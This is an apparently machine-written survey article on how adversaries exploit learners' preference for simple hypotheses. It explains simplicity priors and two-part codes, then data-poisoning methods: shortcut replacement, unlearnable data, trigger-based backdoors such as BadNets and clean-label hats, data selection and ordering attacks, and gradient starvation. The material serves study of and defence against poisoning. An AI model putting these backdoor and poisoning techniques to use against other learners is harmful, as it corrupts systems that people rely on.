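# Adversaries who exploit a learner's preference for simple hypotheses

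## What a preference for simple hypotheses is

A learner, whether a person, a statistical procedure or a neural network, usually has more than one hypothesis that fits what it has seen. Most learners favour the simplest. Philosophers call this rule Occam's razor, and statisticians have built versions of it into their methods for choosing models. Someone who knows that a learner will settle on the simplest fitting hypothesis, and who controls part of the evidence, can try to arrange that evidence so that the hypothesis is false. Researchers disagree about whether a learner in that position should weaken its preference, keep it or make it stricter. The question is difficult partly because "simple" has several meanings, which can rank the same hypotheses differently.

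Take an invented record. An observer notes each evening whether a lamp in the window across the street is on (1) or off (0), and after twelve evenings has this:

1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0

One hypothesis, ALTERNATE, is that the lamp is on every other evening. Another, STOP, is that the lamp is on every other evening through the twelfth and then stays off for good. Both fit the record perfectly, so no statistic computed from the twelve evenings can favour either. But the lamp will be on tomorrow if ALTERNATE is true and off if STOP is true, so an observer with no preference between them can't predict which will happen. Waiting doesn't solve this. If the lamp is on for the thirteenth evening, STOP is refuted, but the hypothesis that the lamp stops after the thirteenth still fits.

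Almost everybody would bet on ALTERNATE, because it is simpler.

### Senses of "simple"

The most mathematically developed sense of simplicity is **description length**, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis in a fixed language. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis is its Kolmogorov complexity, usually written K. STOP is longer than ALTERNATE because it contains ALTERNATE and adds a date and an instruction.

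Which hypothesis is shortest depends on which language is fixed. English is a poor choice. "An angry god threw the lightning" is much shorter in English than Maxwell's equations, but only because, as the essay *Occam's Razor* points out, speaker and listener already share an understanding of the word "angry". A program that simulates electromagnetism is far shorter than one that simulates an angry mind. And a language with a single word for "every other evening through the twelfth, then never" would make STOP the short hypothesis. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. As Grünwald states it in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the shortest programs for the same data in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. Grünwald concedes that the theorem is little help with small samples, where the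 choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax, so it is little help with only twelve evenings of data.

For neural networks, people often take simplicity to mean **small weights**. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and engineers commonly shrink them a little at every training step, a technique called weight decay. In many networks, one can multiply a layer's weights by ten, divide the next layer's by ten and compute exactly the same function, so a better measure of a function's simplicity is the smallest weights with which any network could compute it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that this measure tracks description length, K, for networks that apply the same block repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. As functions grow more complex, the smallest possible total size of the weights (suitably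 scaled) approaches K / log₂ K. This is because the number of bits needed to record the position of each non-zero weight grows with the logarithm of the number of such weights, so n of them hold about n log₂ n bits. The theorem concerns the best network that exists, and Musat states that it leaves open whether training finds that network.

A hypothesis can also be simple because it **uses few features**, meaning that its answer depends on few parts of the input. This is different from having a short description, though the two are easy to confuse. "Is the number of black pixels odd?" is a very short rule that depends on every pixel in the image. Conversely, a rule that looks up one 16-bit meter reading in an arbitrary table of 65,536 yes-or-no entries uses a single feature but takes about 65,536 bits to write down.

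**Low capacity** is a property of a whole class of hypotheses. Capacity measures how many different labellings the class can fit. Its best-known form, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible labelling is matched by some hypothesis in the class. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish simple classes from simple members, and show that a class can have either without the other. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet the class has infinite capacity, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which some curve matches each possible labelling. Conversely, a class of a few very complicated hypotheses can have very low capacity. In the lamp example, the class containing only ALTERNATE and STOP has a capacity of one, which is close to the minimum, but this doesn't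 help a learner choose between the two.

Finally, a pattern may count as simple because a network **learns it early in training**. This depends on the pattern, how it appears in the data, and the training procedure. An arbitrary speckle that is bright and appears in every image of one class may take many bits to describe, but a network can still learn it within a few steps. The odd-or-even rule for pixels takes only a line of code, but ordinary training usually fails to learn it when there are many pixels. Learning early is somewhat connected to having small weights, since Musat lists stopping early among the practices that favour them.

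Both an adversary who wants to exploit a learner's preference and anyone who proposes changing it as a defence therefore need to know which of these senses applies to the learner.

### The simplicity prior and the two-part code

Description length turns into a rule for prediction once it fixes starting probabilities. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis H the weight

$$P(H) \propto 2^{-L(H)}$$

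where L(H) is its description length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that in some language ALTERNATE takes 10 bits and STOP takes 17. ALTERNATE then starts with 2⁷ = 128 times the weight of STOP, and since both fit the record equally well, the odds are still 128 to 1 after twelve evenings.

These weights can serve as probabilities because of a textbook result, the Kraft inequality, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) restates: if no description is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. The correspondence also runs backwards, since any set of probabilities yields description lengths of −log₂ P, rounded up. So every prior is a simplicity prior in some language, a point that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presses against people who recommend simplicity without naming a language. (The best-known choice, Solomonoff's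 universal prior, takes the language to be that of all computer programs.)

Most hypotheses do not fit perfectly, and a learner has to trade simplicity against fit. The two-part code does this by counting both in bits. The learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest total

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$$

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data D for a reader who already has H. If H gives the data probability 1, L(D | H) is zero. If under H every evening is a fair coin toss, L(D | H) is one bit per evening. For labelled examples, L(D | H) becomes the sum of −log₂ p(y | x) over the examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this form.

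With invented costs for L(H), the lamp gives:

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data given the hypothesis | Total | Evening 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTERNATE | 10 | 0 | 10 | on |
| STOP | 17 | 0 | 17 | off |
| A fair coin decides every evening | 3 | 12 | 15 | even odds |
| The twelve outcomes, listed one by one, then a fair coin | 15 | 0 | 15 | even odds |

The last two rows tie because moving twelve bits from the data into the hypothesis compresses nothing. *Occam's Razor* gives the same case with six tosses. The hypothesis that somebody fixed a coin to land HTTHHT fits that record 64 times better than a fair coin does, but specifying the sequence takes six bits, which cancels the gain exactly. After four evenings the coin would have beaten ALTERNATE, by 7 bits to 10, because the learner counts the bits for the hypothesis only once but adds bits for the misfit every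 evening.

Minimising the total is the same as maximising 2^(−L(H)) × P(D | H), which is the simplicity prior multiplied by the fit. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses −log₂ of the hypothesis's weight in place of L(H) from the start. Grünwald regards L(D | H) as settled, since there is only one reasonable code for hypotheses that assign probabilities. L(H) is harder to settle because a given hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another, so a careless choice of code makes the whole procedure arbitrary.

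### Neural networks prefer simple functions without being told to

Ordinary neural networks show a preference for simple hypotheses even though nobody writes a two-part code into them. Researchers call this preference simplicity bias, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures it most directly.

Mingard and colleagues studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers took a ten-layer network large enough to express all of these functions and drew its weights at random 100 million times, without training it. For each draw, they recorded which function the network computed and how complex that function was. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity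 in general, so they used a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm instead.

The probability of drawing a function f was roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K now stands for the Lempel-Ziv measure. This is the form of the simplicity prior. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random will nearly always be complex. A prior of 2^(−K) cancels this growth, and the random networks produced functions of low and high complexity about equally often. With a slightly weaker preference, such as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability of all functions of a given complexity would still rise by a factor of about a million for every 100 bits of added complexity.

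Earlier work had found similar patterns but could not vary the preference, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues varied it in networks with the tanh activation function, where drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference. They trained networks with narrow and wide starting weights on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than guessing on the test half. On simple targets, the networks with the strong preference did well, and those with the weakened preference did significantly worse, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Both did badly on very complex targets. Multiplying the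 measured prior by the fit to the data also predicted quite closely the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, so the preference seen in random draws survives training.

The same manipulation raised error rates on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but those networks are too big for the full calculation, so the argument for them relies on their resemblance to the small case. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias but could not appreciably strengthen it. They set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and leave open why some generalise better than others. They also acknowledge that training adds further preferences, which probably account for much of the progress in large language models. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis (2026)* surveys several other studies that reach similar conclusions about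 randomly initialised networks. Musat's partial results are less encouraging. In very wide looped networks with independently drawn weights, either almost no draws have small weights or almost all the networks produce no output.

Sterkenburg raises a different objection, that it is hardly meaningful to treat a prior matching one popular compression algorithm as "the" universal simplicity prior. This seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the measurement. It also matters less to an adversary than to a philosopher, because an adversary only needs to know which false hypotheses this particular network will learn easily.

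### Why the preference usually pays

Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from one source, and that the learner will later face the same source. A false hypothesis that errs on a fraction ε of cases then survives m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^k hypotheses have descriptions of k bits or fewer. The chance that any of them is this bad and still fits everything is therefore at most 2^k × e^(−εm). Setting that chance to δ and solving gives

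$$\varepsilon = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

If a learner finds a 100-bit hypothesis that fits 10,000 examples, we can be 99 per cent confident that the hypothesis's error rate is below about 0.74 per cent. Mingard and colleagues use a bound of this kind, and Musat derives one that uses the size of the weights instead of the hypothesis's length in bits.

The derivation doesn't assume that the world is simple. A short hypothesis that fits the data can be trusted because there are few short hypotheses, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit by luck. Any other list of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, fixed in advance, would give the same guarantee however long the hypotheses were, which is why Sterkenburg and colleagues attribute it to the hypothesis class.

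The bound does not guarantee that a short hypothesis will fit, since that depends on the data. Averaged over every conceivable target, no learner does better than any other. The usual explanation for the success of neural networks is that real data contain simple patterns. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is a substantive assumption, and that calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like a theorem. One defence they consider is that people collect and tidy data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. If people can do this unintentionally, someone can also plant such patterns deliberately.

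An adversary breaks the assumption at the start of the derivation that the examples are independent draws from the source the learner will later face. The factor (1 − ε)^m applies when a false hypothesis can fit all m examples only by chance. Someone who chooses the examples can pick a short false hypothesis and show only cases that it gets right, so it survives with probability 1 for any m. For example, if the lamp's owner knows that the observer across the street is about to bet on whether the lamp will be lit on the thirteenth evening, the owner can alternate it on and off for twelve evenings, then break the pattern by leaving it off on the thirteenth.

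## Three ways to make the simplest hypothesis wrong

The lamp's owner controls everything the observer sees. Most adversaries control less, and how they can exploit a learner's preference for simplicity depends on which parts of its evidence they control and how much they know about the learner.

### What an adversary may control and know

An adversary may be able to choose which examples a learner sees, change their contents, change their labels, or withhold some of them. An example that the adversary has added or altered is a **poisoned example**. Researchers usually assume the adversary has only some of these powers and limit their use. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), one adversary may alter up to n examples within fixed bounds, while a stronger one may replace n examples with anything. The adversary in *On Robustness of Linear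 Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) can flip labels but can't change the inputs. It is often more realistic to assume that the adversary controls the inputs but not the labels. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software labels them.

An attacker can do harm by controlling only the order of the training examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in an image classifier using only genuine, correctly labelled pictures. A **backdoor** is learned behaviour that appears only when a certain mark, the **trigger**, is present. They chose which pictures the network saw at each step so that the pictures' combined effect on the weights resembled that of pictures altered to plant the backdoor. With access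 to the model, they made it behave as they wanted on an average of 91 per cent of triggered inputs, compared with 99 per cent when they used altered pictures. Without access, the average was 68 per cent.

Reordering the training data exploits the training procedure more than the preference for short hypotheses. The total in a two-part code is a sum over the examples, so their order doesn't affect it, and a learner that actually minimised the total would be immune to pure reordering. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) therefore treats an attacker who can only reorder correct data separately from one who adds examples to a set that the learner then shuffles.

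Adversaries also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the learner's training data, architecture and settings, and black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit queries. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An adversary exploiting a simplicity preference benefits most from knowing how the learner ranks hypotheses.

Research on machine teaching shows how much it helps to know that a learner prefers simple hypotheses. In machine teaching, a teacher picks examples to lead a learner to a particular hypothesis. In one scheme from *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024), the learner guesses the simplest hypothesis consistent with the examples. The teacher knows this and looks for the smallest set of examples that makes the intended hypothesis the simplest one left. When the hypotheses were programs in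 a small general-purpose language, the examples were usually smaller than the program they identified. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, had already pointed out that the teacher might be an adversary, in which case the theory of optimal teaching measures what the adversary can and can't do.

An adversary has a harder task than an honest teacher. Both must rule out every hypothesis simpler than the intended one, but the adversary's intended hypothesis is false, so the adversary must also stop the learner from preferring the true one. Three ways of doing this are replacement, addition and selection.

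### Replacement

In replacement, the adversary plants a false rule that is shorter than the true rule and fits the training data equally well. The planted rule relies on a **shortcut**, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the labels in training but not where the learner is later used.

Shortcuts also occur naturally. More data usually defeats these, as Marty and colleagues explain, because the bits for their errors keep adding up. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that the true rule takes 1,000 bits and predicts every label perfectly, while a shortcut takes 50 bits and is right 90 per cent of the time. Under the shortcut, each label costs on average

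$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and under the true rule it costs nothing. After N examples the totals are therefore 50 + 0.47N and 1,000. The true rule starts 950 bits behind and overtakes the shortcut after about 2,030 examples.

An adversary who can edit the examples can make the shortcut more accurate, which delays this:

| Shortcut is right on | Bits per label | True rule overtakes after |
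|---|---|---|
| 90% of examples | 0.469 | about 2,030 examples |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 11,800 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 83,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

If the shortcut is always right, the totals stay at 50 and 1,000 no matter how many examples there are, so collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. But the adversary has to influence almost every example, because a learner with 83,000 examples will recover if even one in a thousand contradicts the shortcut.

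Unlearnable data is a case of replacement. People make it by altering their pictures slightly so that a network trained on them learns the alterations instead of the content. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to predict the labels from the alterations alone. It fitted the alterations from four of the five methods they tested perfectly and those from the fifth with 91.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.9 per cent on the original pictures. The 50-bit figure shouldn't be taken literally here, because the alterations are simple in the sense that a very simple model can use them, and they may not have short descriptions.

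With replacement, the adversary does not need to do anything after training. Ordinary inputs lack the planted feature, so the learner fails on them.

### Addition

The adversary can also leave the true rule in place and get the learner to add a simple false exception. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. The adversary adds a small mark to some typical spam messages and gets them into the training set with the label "not spam". The filter still learns to recognise spam, but it also learns to let through anything that carries the mark. Its owner is unlikely to notice, because ordinary mail doesn't carry the mark and the filter handles it correctly.

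Backdoor attacks of this kind date from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. On ordinary signs, the classifier lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy. NIST calls this the first backdoor poisoning attack. Later researchers made triggers harder to see, removed the need for false labels, and extended the method to speech, text and malware detection.

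The bits work out differently from those in replacement. Keep the 1,000-bit true rule, and suppose that it takes another 60 bits to add the clause "unless the mark is present, in which case not spam". Suppose also that the learner allows for 1 per cent of labels being wrong, so that it gives the label it expects a probability of 0.99. A label that agrees with the hypothesis then costs 0.0145 bits. A poisoned label that the hypothesis doesn't explain costs −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. With a million clean messages and ten poisoned ones, the totals are:

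| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Clean labels | Poisoned labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1,000 | 14,500 | 66.4 | 15,566.4 |
| True rule with the trigger clause | 1,060 | 14,500 | 0.1 | 15,560.1 |

Including the clause makes the total description about 6 bits shorter, which corresponds to odds of nearly 80 to 1 in its favour under the simplicity prior. Nine poisoned messages would not quite have been enough. The clean labels take the same number of bits to encode under both hypotheses, so they don't affect the comparison, and ten poisoned messages are enough whether the learner has a thousand clean messages or a billion.

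Manoj and Blum prove a result of the same form for learners that pick any hypothesis from a class, as long as it fits all the training data. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the capacity of the class, the attack success rate the adversary wants and the risk of failure they will accept, but not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share of the data can therefore be vanishingly small. Manoj and Blum describe the outcome as learning "two classifiers in one", which is possible only if the class has room for the second. They call this room memorization capacity.

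Clean data can still protect the learner if some of them contain the trigger. Each marked spam message with its correct label reduces the clause's advantage by about 6.6 bits, canceling one poisoned message. An adversary therefore wants a trigger that clean data never contain. In Manoj and Blum's model of linear classifiers, the clean data vary only in some directions, and the trigger shifts an input in one of the others. If there are enough unused directions, one chosen at random will work, so the adversary doesn't need to know what the clean data look like. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any direction is entirely unused. A trigger of a given size works best in the direction where the clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it.

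The number of poisoned labels the adversary needs also depends on the learner's tolerance for noise. If the learner allowed for 10 per cent of labels being wrong instead of 1 per cent, the penalty for each unexplained poisoned label would be only 3.3 bits, and the adversary would need 19 poisoned labels.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without using false labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the label "cat" unchanged. Networks trained on the altered collection tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. The true rule already fits the altered pictures, but a learner that is still unsure about them can save a little by adding a clause about hats. If its existing rule gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9,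 a clause that raises this to 0.99 saves about 0.14 bits per picture, so it would take nearly 440 pictures to offset the length of a 60-bit clause. This fits NIST's observation that backdoors with correct labels typically need more poisoned examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude more broadly from the hats that nothing intrinsic distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They found that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes ImageNet classifiers label it "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training set. So any method for detecting backdoors has to assume something about the data or the attack. Their argument seems right, and the bit-counting makes the difficulty clear. A handful of examples that share an unusual feature and break the general rule could also be a genuine rare exception. Khaddaj and colleagues mention rare dog breeds, which a network learns quickly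 from a few pictures. A learner that rejected every exception supported by only ten examples would miss some of these breeds too.

Unlike replacement, addition usually requires the adversary to act again after training, by putting the trigger on the inputs it wants the learner to get wrong. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

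### Selection

An adversary using selection shows the learner only data on which the true and false hypotheses agree. Every example can be genuine and correctly labelled, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. Marty and colleagues discuss a standard task in which a network must distinguish water birds from land birds, and can classify most photographs correctly by checking for water in the background. An ordinary collection includes some ducks on grass, which this shortcut gets wrong, but an adversary who assembles the collection can leave those photographs out. Similarly, the operator of a Ponzi scheme shows investors a record of punctual payments that an honest fund could also have produced.

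A learner using a two-part code picks the shorter of two hypotheses that fit all the data equally well, however much data there is. Twelve thousand evenings with the lamp wouldn't narrow ALTERNATE's 7-bit lead over STOP, and would probably widen it a little, since a later stopping date takes more bits to write. Selecting data to hide the cases on which two hypotheses differ can therefore, by itself, mislead such a learner only if the false hypothesis is shorter than the true one.

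How much harm selection can do depends heavily on whether the learner also has some examples that the adversary didn't choose. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, studied an adversary who looks at n independently drawn examples and then adds as many more as it likes, all correctly labelled. The adversary can't make the true hypothesis look bad, because it still fits everything. And any hypothesis with a high error rate still has to survive the n fair examples. Larsen and colleagues prove that a learner that outputs any fitting hypothesis from a class of VC dimension d has an expected error of at most order

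$$\frac{d}{n}\,\log\frac{n}{d}$$

no matter how many examples the adversary adds. The best possible rate without an adversary is of order d/n, so the adversary can cost this learner at most the logarithm, a factor of about 7 when d is 10 and n is 10,000 (ignoring constants). The guarantee covers a learner that picks the simplest fitting hypothesis in the class.

Some more sophisticated learners do much worse. One algorithm, which is within a factor of two of optimal on fair data, treats every example as if it could have been the one left out for testing. Larsen and colleagues built a case with a VC dimension of only 1 where adding n examples, again all correctly labelled, raises the algorithm's expected error to 25 per cent. If the adversary must choose the added examples before seeing the fair ones, the algorithm is near-optimal again.

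Withholding data can be worse than adding it, because withholding damages the fair sample itself. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study learners that estimate an unknown probability distribution from a sample. They prove that, for some families of distributions, a learner can estimate as accurately as it likes from an untouched sample, but not from one that an adversary has thinned out. For these families, even with unlimited data, no learner can keep its error within a fixed multiple of the fraction removed. In their proof, the adversary deletes data until samples from clearly different distributions look alike. An adversary who can only add data, but sees the sample first, can do equivalent damage by adding to one sample what it would have deleted from another. Lechner and colleagues describe the estimation problem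 as somewhat contrived, so the result shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it is common.

### Whether the false hypothesis is simpler than the truth

Under replacement, the false hypothesis is simpler than the truth (50 bits against 1,000 in the example above). The same is true under selection (10 bits against 17 in the lamp example). Under addition, the false hypothesis is more complex than the truth (1,060 bits against 1,000) because it contains the entire true rule plus an extra clause. The learner still prefers it because the adversary has poisoned the data so that the true rule fits badly, and the false hypothesis is the simplest one that fits.

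The planted part of a backdoored hypothesis is very simple. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) isolated the parts of each picture that backdoored networks relied on, and found that the link between trigger and label was much simpler than natural links between pictures and labels, whatever the trigger looked like. Networks often needed only a fragment of the trigger. That finding concerns the 60-bit clause, but the network must also learn the 1,000-bit rule, or it would fail on clean inputs and its owner would reject it.

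Because of this difference, changing the strength of the preference helps against one method and hurts against another. If the learner counts every bit of the hypothesis twice, the trigger clause counts as 120 bits, and the adversary needs 19 poisoned examples instead of ten. But the true rule then starts 1,900 bits behind the shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time, and takes about 4,050 examples to overtake it instead of 2,030. If the learner counts every bit of the hypothesis as half a bit, the true rule overtakes the shortcut after about 1,010 examples, but the adversary needs only five poisoned examples to make the learner accept the trigger clause. Weakening the preference doesn't help against a shortcut that is always right. The learner picks that shortcut if it penalizes length at all, and otherwise has no reason to choose either rule over the other.

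## The case for weakening the preference

The main argument for weakening the preference is that if a learner relies only on the easiest feature that predicts the labels, anyone who can plant an easy feature decides what it learns, even without knowing the true rule or whether there is one. A learner with no reason to choose between a shortcut and the true rule can at least consider both and look for a case on which they differ, whereas one that penalises length never considers the true rule.

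How much this matters depends on whether real learners rely that exclusively on simple features, and on how hard it is to plant such a feature. There is good evidence on both for image classifiers.

### Relying on the easiest feature alone

Ordinary photographs are a poor test because nobody can list their features or say how simple each one is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets with known features and measured each feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts a classifier needs to use it. A "linear" feature needs one cut, because all the positive examples lie on one side of zero and all the negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands. In one dataset, every example had 50 features, one linear and 49 five-slab, and each predicted the label perfectly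 by itself.

Shah and colleagues randomised features to find out which ones a trained network used. They replaced a feature's values with values from other examples, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all 49 complex features did not change their accuracy or even their confidence. The result was the same for three kinds of network, and with 249 complex features instead of 49. The networks could learn the complex features. When the researchers removed the linear one, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100 per cent accuracy.

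In an image version, every picture in one class showed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and every picture in the other showed a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

In these datasets the simple feature was as good as the others, so the data gave a learner no reason to prefer another. But Shah and colleagues also tested a noisy linear feature, which could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, alongside seven-slab features that were still perfect. The networks still used only the linear feature and got about 95 per cent of new examples right. A two-part code would have switched to a perfect feature given enough examples. The simplicity bias of trained networks can therefore be more extreme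 than that of a two-part code, and some of the objections to the networks' bias don't apply to the code.

Relying only on the simplest feature also makes a network easy to fool after training. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained network misclassify it. An attacker would have to change many features at once to fool a network that used all 50, but has to change only one if the network relies on that one alone. Shah and colleagues computed perturbations that work on nearly any input, and found that more than 99 per cent of each perturbation's size fell on the simplest feature. Networks of different designs had essentially the same weak point, so an attacker could find it on their own network and use it against somebody else's.

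These are artificial datasets, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, went some way towards showing that they do. They proved a theorem for any dataset in which the features are independent of each other once the label is fixed. One feature, x₁, must separate the classes with a single cut, with every example at least a distance γ from zero, where γ is 1 or more. No other feature may separate them with a single cut, though at least one must do so with several. The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If training converges, then under some technical conditions the network's output is proportional to

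$$\max(0,\ 1+\gamma x_1)\;-\;\max(0,\ 1-\gamma x_1)$$

None of the other features appears in this formula, however many there are. Training such a network leads to the weights that separate the classes by the widest margin for their size, and under these conditions that means putting all the weight on x₁.

Practical networks are deeper and narrower than this. Morwani and colleagues also trained one-hidden-layer networks on real photographs, including the water birds and land birds, and found that the networks depended on only a few directions in the input. A second network, trained on the photographs with those directions removed, still classified them accurately, so the photographs contained other useful features that the first network had not used.

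### How one feature starves another

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes how this happens during training. Classification networks usually learn by reducing the sum of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. (Up to a constant, this sum is the number of bits for the data in a two-part code.) Each example pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to 1 − p. With two classes, p starts at around 0.5, so 1 − p is also around 0.5. Once the network has used a quickly learned feature to raise p to 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01 and the push is about fifty times weaker. This leaves little push for learning a slower feature in the same example.

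A small shift in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just pass between them, and the network learned the straight line and ignored the vertical coordinate. Training for longer, adding weight decay and changing the architecture did not restore the curved boundary. They also proved, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

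Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from earlier work. A network studies a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can fit the book perfectly by learning to read the arrows, which leaves no training signal for learning chess. They argue that the harm comes from failing to learn chess too, when the book contains everything needed for it, and that learning the arrows does no harm in itself.

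Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone, so the training examples continue to change its weights and it learns other features. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where fewer than 1 per cent of the training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. In another test, on coloured digits, colour predicted the label in training but mostly predicted the wrong one afterwards, and accuracy rose from 24 to 68 per cent. The network had still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. The researchers tuned the penalty using pictures from the changed conditions, which a learner facing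 an adversary may not have.

Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature still predicts the label after training, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

The neglect extends to whole groups of examples. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained networks on an easy group and a hard group of equal size, with no shortcut linking group to label. The accuracy gap between the groups was wider than when each group had its own network.

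### Planting an easy feature

Unlearnable data show how little effort it takes to exploit a preference for simple hypotheses. Yu and colleagues found that a linear model fits the alterations almost perfectly, which suggested that the alterations might only need to be linearly separable, meaning that flat cuts can sort them by label. To test this, they made alterations with almost no other structure. They scattered random points around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, one corner for each class, turned each coordinate into a square patch of pixels, and made the result too faint to visibly change the pictures they added it to. The procedure uses the labels but not the pictures, and it takes less than three seconds, compared with an hour or more for earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10 per cent, the accuracy of ResNet-18 (a standard image network) fell from 94.7 to 13.5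 per cent. Without the patches, the random cropping and flipping that engineers routinely apply to training pictures was enough to keep accuracy high.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, get a similar result using only a linear classifier. They train it on the clean pictures, then alter each picture so that the classifier gets little information from the content but can predict the label from the alteration. This takes about 40 seconds, compared with 15 hours for one well-known older method, and it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.8 per cent. When they add the alterations to unrelated test pictures chosen at random, the trained network gives the alteration's label 96 per cent of the time, so its output depends very little on the picture underneath.

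How fast a network learns the alterations matters too. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, compared 25 ways of altering CIFAR-10. For each one, they recorded how many epochs (passes through the data) the network needed to bring its training loss below a fixed threshold, and its peak accuracy on clean pictures over 100 epochs. The faster the network learned the alterations, the lower its peak accuracy tended to be. Faint grids of 4 or 16 coloured squares, with one pattern per class, were among the most damaging and held the peak to about 24.5 per cent. Alterations based on stronger adversarial perturbations did not reliably do more damage. These results fit gradient starvation well, since a network that learns one feature in the first epoch has little time to learn the others.

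However, linear separability can't be the whole explanation. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable data still classify more than 30 per cent of clean pictures correctly, whereas deep networks may do no better than guessing. Autoregressive noise, in which a fixed formula determines each pixel from its neighbours, is also effective, yet it is harder to separate linearly than clean photographs are. It cuts ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.5 to 17.4 per cent but leaves a small two-layer network's accuracy at about 56 per cent.

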